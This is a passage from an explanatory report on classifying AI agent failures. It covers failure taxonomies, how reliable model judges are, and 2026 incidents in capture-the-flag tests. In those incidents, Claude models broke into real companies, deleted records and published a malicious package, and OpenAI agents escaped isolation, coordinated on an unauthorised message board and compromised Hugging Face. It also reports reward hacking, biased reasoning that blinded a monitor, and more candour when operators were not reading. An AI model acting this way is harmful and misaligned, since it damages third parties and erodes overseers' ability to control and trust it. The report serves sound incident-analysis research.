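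*AgentDoG2* (2026) extends the scheme to 18 sources, 21 kinds of failure and 11 harms. Its new benchmark has 1,000 traces, averaging 49 tool calls each, because some dangers only become visible over many steps. For example, an agent might give someone temporary access to a file and never withdraw it. Some of the added risks, such as concealing destructive side effects, are harder to describe without guessing at motives, because an agent that forgot to mention a deleted file would leave much the same trace as one that hid the deletion.

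*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this problem in a legal task. One agent said it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but another agent, which it never contacted, had the report. The researchers say that an outsider can't distinguish such an error from deliberate deception without the logs of each agent's surroundings. Those logs show what an agent had access to and what it did, but that isn't always enough to establish why it did it. A label such as "wrongly reported a document as missing" is accurate whether the agent made a mistake or meant to deceive.

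### A judge that agrees with itself

People can label a few hundred traces, but larger studies usually rely on a language model for the labeling. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help when a task leaves out something they need. One database question asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Models that solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information solved only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask.

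The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 assign two labels to each of more than 3,600 failed traces. The first was the area of the failure, which was tool use, logic or alignment. The second was the specific error, such as never making the crucial tool call, using the wrong parameters or submitting an answer despite evidence that it was wrong.

The judge's kappa of 0.928 measured its agreement with itself when it labelled the same traces again. Suppose a judge sorts 100 failures into "tool use" and "logic" twice, with 50 in each category both times, and gives 96 of them the same label. Chance would produce 50 matches, so its kappa with itself is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92. If experts also put 50 in each category but agree with the judge on only 60, its kappa with the experts is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. Such a judge is often wrong, but running it again won't expose its errors because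 it makes them consistently.

Trinh and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement by reviewing random samples and refining the definitions until they found no systematic disagreements. They don't report how often people and the judge agreed. The paper's 97% precision figure is for a different judge, which decided whether an agent's question was relevant.

The researchers use the labels to describe each model's character. They say Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises that it is stuck and submits an answer anyway. This behaviour accounted for 45% of its alignment failures on database tasks when it couldn't ask for help, but that is nine traces out of 20, so a few wrong labels would noticeably change the figure.

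The AdaMAST experiments show how far agreement between judges can exceed their accuracy. Four language models labelled 117 traces that human experts had already labelled using 20 detailed categories. On the detailed categories, the models' kappas with one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, but their kappas with the experts were only 0.30 to 0.33. The models agreed with the experts much more on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), with kappas from 0.54 to 0.74.

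A panel of models also matched the experts' broad areas more closely when it used AdaMAST's own categories (kappa 0.68) than when it used the list of 20 (0.52). This is good evidence that the tailored categories describe failures people recognise. It is weaker evidence that a model can pick the right one of 29 detailed categories, and an engineer making a repair would rely on that choice.

### Comparable lists and fitted lists

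A fixed list such as MAST lets a company compare the number of verification failures in two systems, or in the same system a year apart. It can't do this with the detailed categories of two AdaMAST lists that have little in common. Even for one system, the categories may change. During the search on OlympiadBench problems, AdaMAST revised its list more than once, and 12 of 28 categories had stopped appearing by the 92nd round. Their disappearance may reflect real improvement, but anyone plotting the number of failures over time would have to check that the definitions had stayed the same.

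However, a fixed list of failures carries over assumptions from the systems it was based on. MAST's categories suit agents that share a goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and each held private information. They needed 20 new failure modes, defined by whether an agent served its own side and followed the rules of the exchange. For example, if several sellers' agents quietly coordinate to keep prices high, they work together well but leave the buyer worse off.

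AgentDoG takes a middle course by keeping its three dimensions fixed and changing the detailed labels. It adds labels such as destructive changes to a workspace for coding agents, and approval bypass for agents that work across several applications. AdaMAST does much the same with its three places for repair. Results remain comparable at the top level, but only roughly. For example, two systems might both have 40% role failures, one because a checker approves everything and the other because a coordinator loses answers, so the same repair wouldn't help both.

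A company can use both a fixed list of failures to compare systems and a fitted one to guide repairs, as long as it keeps the traces so that people can relabel them later.

Either kind can miss failures, especially if annotators see the list before they read the traces and look only for what is on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a better test of coverage. Three annotators first described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then checked how many of these descriptions matched a label in the taxonomy.

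## Whether the model or its surroundings failed in the 2026 security tests

A company that keeps full traces can relabel a failure when better evidence arrives, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July it attributed a series of break-ins by its Claude models mainly to a faulty test setup, and in September it reclassified the models' behaviour as misaligned.

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block an attack. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could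 look for the flag.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Staff found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but acknowledged that the line between the two isn't sharp. The models had done what the exercise asked, and none had pursued a goal of its own. Designers of such tests commonly add realistic details, so the models couldn't treat realism as clear evidence that a target was real.

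While collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, staff found a set that their first search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
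| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's systems after it accidentally disabled its own target | It used up its token budget |

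In September, Anthropic named two forms of misalignment in these runs. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue the task even when this could cause harm. The company still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide anything and no coordination between models. It considered the behaviour a more severe form of something it had seen before.

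### Evidence that should have stopped them

The July verdict depended on the claim that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. Anthropic had drawn this claim from the models' written reasoning, and later said it should have avoided such strong claims on that basis. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, often after editing the evidence the models saw. They also interrupted runs to ask the models questions, and used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words.

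If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it stop. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Adding one line that said outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

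The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had described only 1% that way during the run. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, whereas the model in the run often didn't address the question. The prompt also gave the model a good reason to expect a simulation, and the copies hadn't seen it.

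Some discounting was therefore reasonable, but only up to a point. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that everything it meets is simulated, and it then sees a reply three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. The odds of a real system rise from 1:99 to 3:99, so "simulated" is still the better guess. After five independent replies like this, the odds are 243:99, or 71% in favour of a real system. A model that starts again from 99% with each new reply will never reach that conclusion.

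Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge a possible effect on the real world as it carried out its plan. It did so in about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions shortly after committing to the plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and almost none when it published the package at around action 1,400. It also acknowledged harm more often when the researchers described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, against 13%).

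Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It explicitly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business hardly changed the rate (67%). A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading with no attempt to change anything. A firm prohibition in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

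In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it was the only model that continued after recognising a real system. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. The two reports don't contradict each other about what Opus 4.7 did. But a model that stops when it learns it lacks permission is easier to correct than one that continues after acknowledging that its target may be real.

The internal research model had looked best in July because it stopped by itself. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and had wrongly decided that it was inside a complete replica. When researchers replayed this period, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. They then replayed the moment when it recognised a real company, allowing up to ten further actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping,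 the chance that it had stopped after n stretches would be

1 − 0.945ⁿ,

which passes one half at n = 13, or about 130 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are strongly correlated, the model might have continued indefinitely.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of these, a tool that describes the model's internal activity in sentences indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the model's text questioned the simulation. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

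The other methods have limits too. The wording of a question changed the answers, and edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original tests. Language models also did much of the grading, and staff couldn't check all of it. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions equally. The best support for the new verdict comes from these comparisons, in which Mythos 5's statements about its target changed but its actions didn't.

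### Two tests of cause

The September assessment kept the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This conclusion comes from a removal test, in which a factor counts as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and the misconfiguration meets that standard.

Under a comparison test, only something that differed between the runs can explain why some went on and others stopped. Every run had an open connection, so the connection can't explain why the internal research model withdrew and Opus 4.7 didn't. By this test, the explanation has to be luck or a difference between the models or their tasks.

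The two results are compatible because the harm needed both an open connection and a model that kept going.

| | Model stops at real systems | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Test is isolated | No outside harm | No outside harm |
| Test is open to the internet | Little or no outside harm | Outside harm |

In the bottom right-hand cell, changing either factor prevents the harm, so the events don't establish a single root cause. An engineer responsible for the network will reasonably name the connection as the cause, and someone responsible for training, just as reasonably, the model.

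Other factors pass the removal test as well, at least in replays or later checks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remind Mythos 5 of the task's limits just before its next step | It stopped at once in 90% of replays, compared with none without a reminder |
| Let the internal research model end a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target dead |
| Tell Opus 4.7 that access is prohibited | It left the real company alone |
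| Switch on the filters that guard the released Claude Fable 5 against hacking | They would have blocked all three of the incidents reported in July |

The run with an early version of Opus 4.6 shows why a model needs a working way to give up. After identifying that its task had become impossible, the model tried to end it, but a separate configuration error made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic is less concerned about this run than about the others, partly because of these attempts, although the model never questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it attacked instead.

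A model's failure can also disable a safeguard in its surroundings. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This could correctly be recorded as either a monitoring failure or an effect of the model's biased reasoning.

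The models in the July version of the comparison test had faced different exercises, which weakened the comparison. To make a fairer comparison, researchers placed several models at the same points in the transcripts and recorded how often each declined to proceed on its next turn.

| Model | At Mythos 5's decision to publish | Where the internal research model turned to neighbouring systems |
|---|---|---|
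| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | About 25% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | About 25% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% |

These figures are approximate, and each replay put a model in the middle of another model's work for a single turn. Even so, they suggest that replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would have helped greatly in one situation and made things worse in the other, so nobody can say what share of the outcome was due to the model without specifying the situation.

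A later case involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and the other two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts can't show which was more prone to such behaviour. The actions in AISI's tests show that closing the accidental connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents but not removed the tendency behind the most serious one.

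When two of its outside testers had incidents of their own, OpenAI (2026) attributed them to a combination of test configurations, controls and the growing capabilities of its models. An incident record could likewise have separate fields for the model and its surroundings, in line with the complementary views in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

### An unknown fault in training

Calling the behaviour misaligned doesn't explain how the models acquired it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, thinks incident investigations should ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

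Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Mild forms were present throughout. In about 2–3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it, for instance by deciding that the tests wouldn't check. In about 0.025% of episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from computer tasks with flaws that made them impossible to complete as intended. In one example, the model used a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". Both habits became less common as training went on, which would be surprising if rewards were steadily strengthening them.

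Google DeepMind's 2025 classification could accommodate the change of verdict without further evidence. In July, false information in the prompt seemed to explain the attacks, and the classification counts harm caused by circumstances a system had no information about as a mistake. By September, the way the models handled information they did have partly explained the attacks, which makes the failure misalignment. Calling it outer or inner, however, requires knowing what went wrong in training, and the evidence supports at least three accounts of that.

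The flawed computer tasks may have rewarded bad conduct. If they did, the failure would be an outer one, meaning a fault in the rewards, and under the rule DeepMind's team used in 2022, even a few wrongly rewarded episodes would be enough to classify it that way. But nobody has shown that such episodes produced the behaviour in the incident.

Alternatively, the feedback may have been acceptable, but the model may have generalised badly from it. In those training tasks Mythos 5 was right that the websites were fake, and guessing a password on a fake website harms nobody. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume, when in doubt, that they are in one. On this account the failure is inner and resembles the one in CoinRun, with the assumption "this is simulated" in place of "the coin is at the end". As in Shah's quiz, the label would change if good feedback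 also had to take account of the model's reasons.

A lack of training in accepting failure may also have contributed to the model's behavior. Anthropic had built a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, but now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1.

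The experiment shows that extra training helps, but the lack of the missing tasks probably did not start the habit. Several older models, including Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, had worse average scores than Mythos 5 on the same test. The experiment does not favour either label, because the additional tasks changed both what the developers rewarded and the range of situations in training. Adding them could count as a repair to the reward or as the equivalent of moving the coin.

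Developers can make repairs without first deciding whether the model or its surroundings failed. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the flawed tasks and added more training in accepting failure. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only when they wrote that the environment was fake, which was true in this exercise.

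METR's investigation of the four incidents may establish more about their origin. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published separately in October, relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August, so it doesn't contain the investigation's findings.

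### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident that prompted Anthropic's search. Models in OpenAI's own security tests got around the controls meant to isolate them, rather than finding a connection that someone had left open by accident. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up an unauthorised message board, shared discoveries and divided up the work.

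OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also identifies a possible cause in training more clearly than Anthropic does. During a training run that contributed to the model, complicated forms of cheating became more common and earned rewards, which OpenAI thinks may have encouraged similar behaviour in the tests. Unauthorised communication also increased during such a run. An experiment by Anthropic fits this explanation. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of its production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit rewards did so in 38% of runs.

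The surroundings still made a large difference. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. One team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how serious that activity was.

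Even with better evidence about training, the reward in the test explains little about why the agents kept attacking Hugging Face. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the grader also checked whether a solution used the intended method, so they continued the attacks to find a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the additional attacks did not improve the agents' scores.
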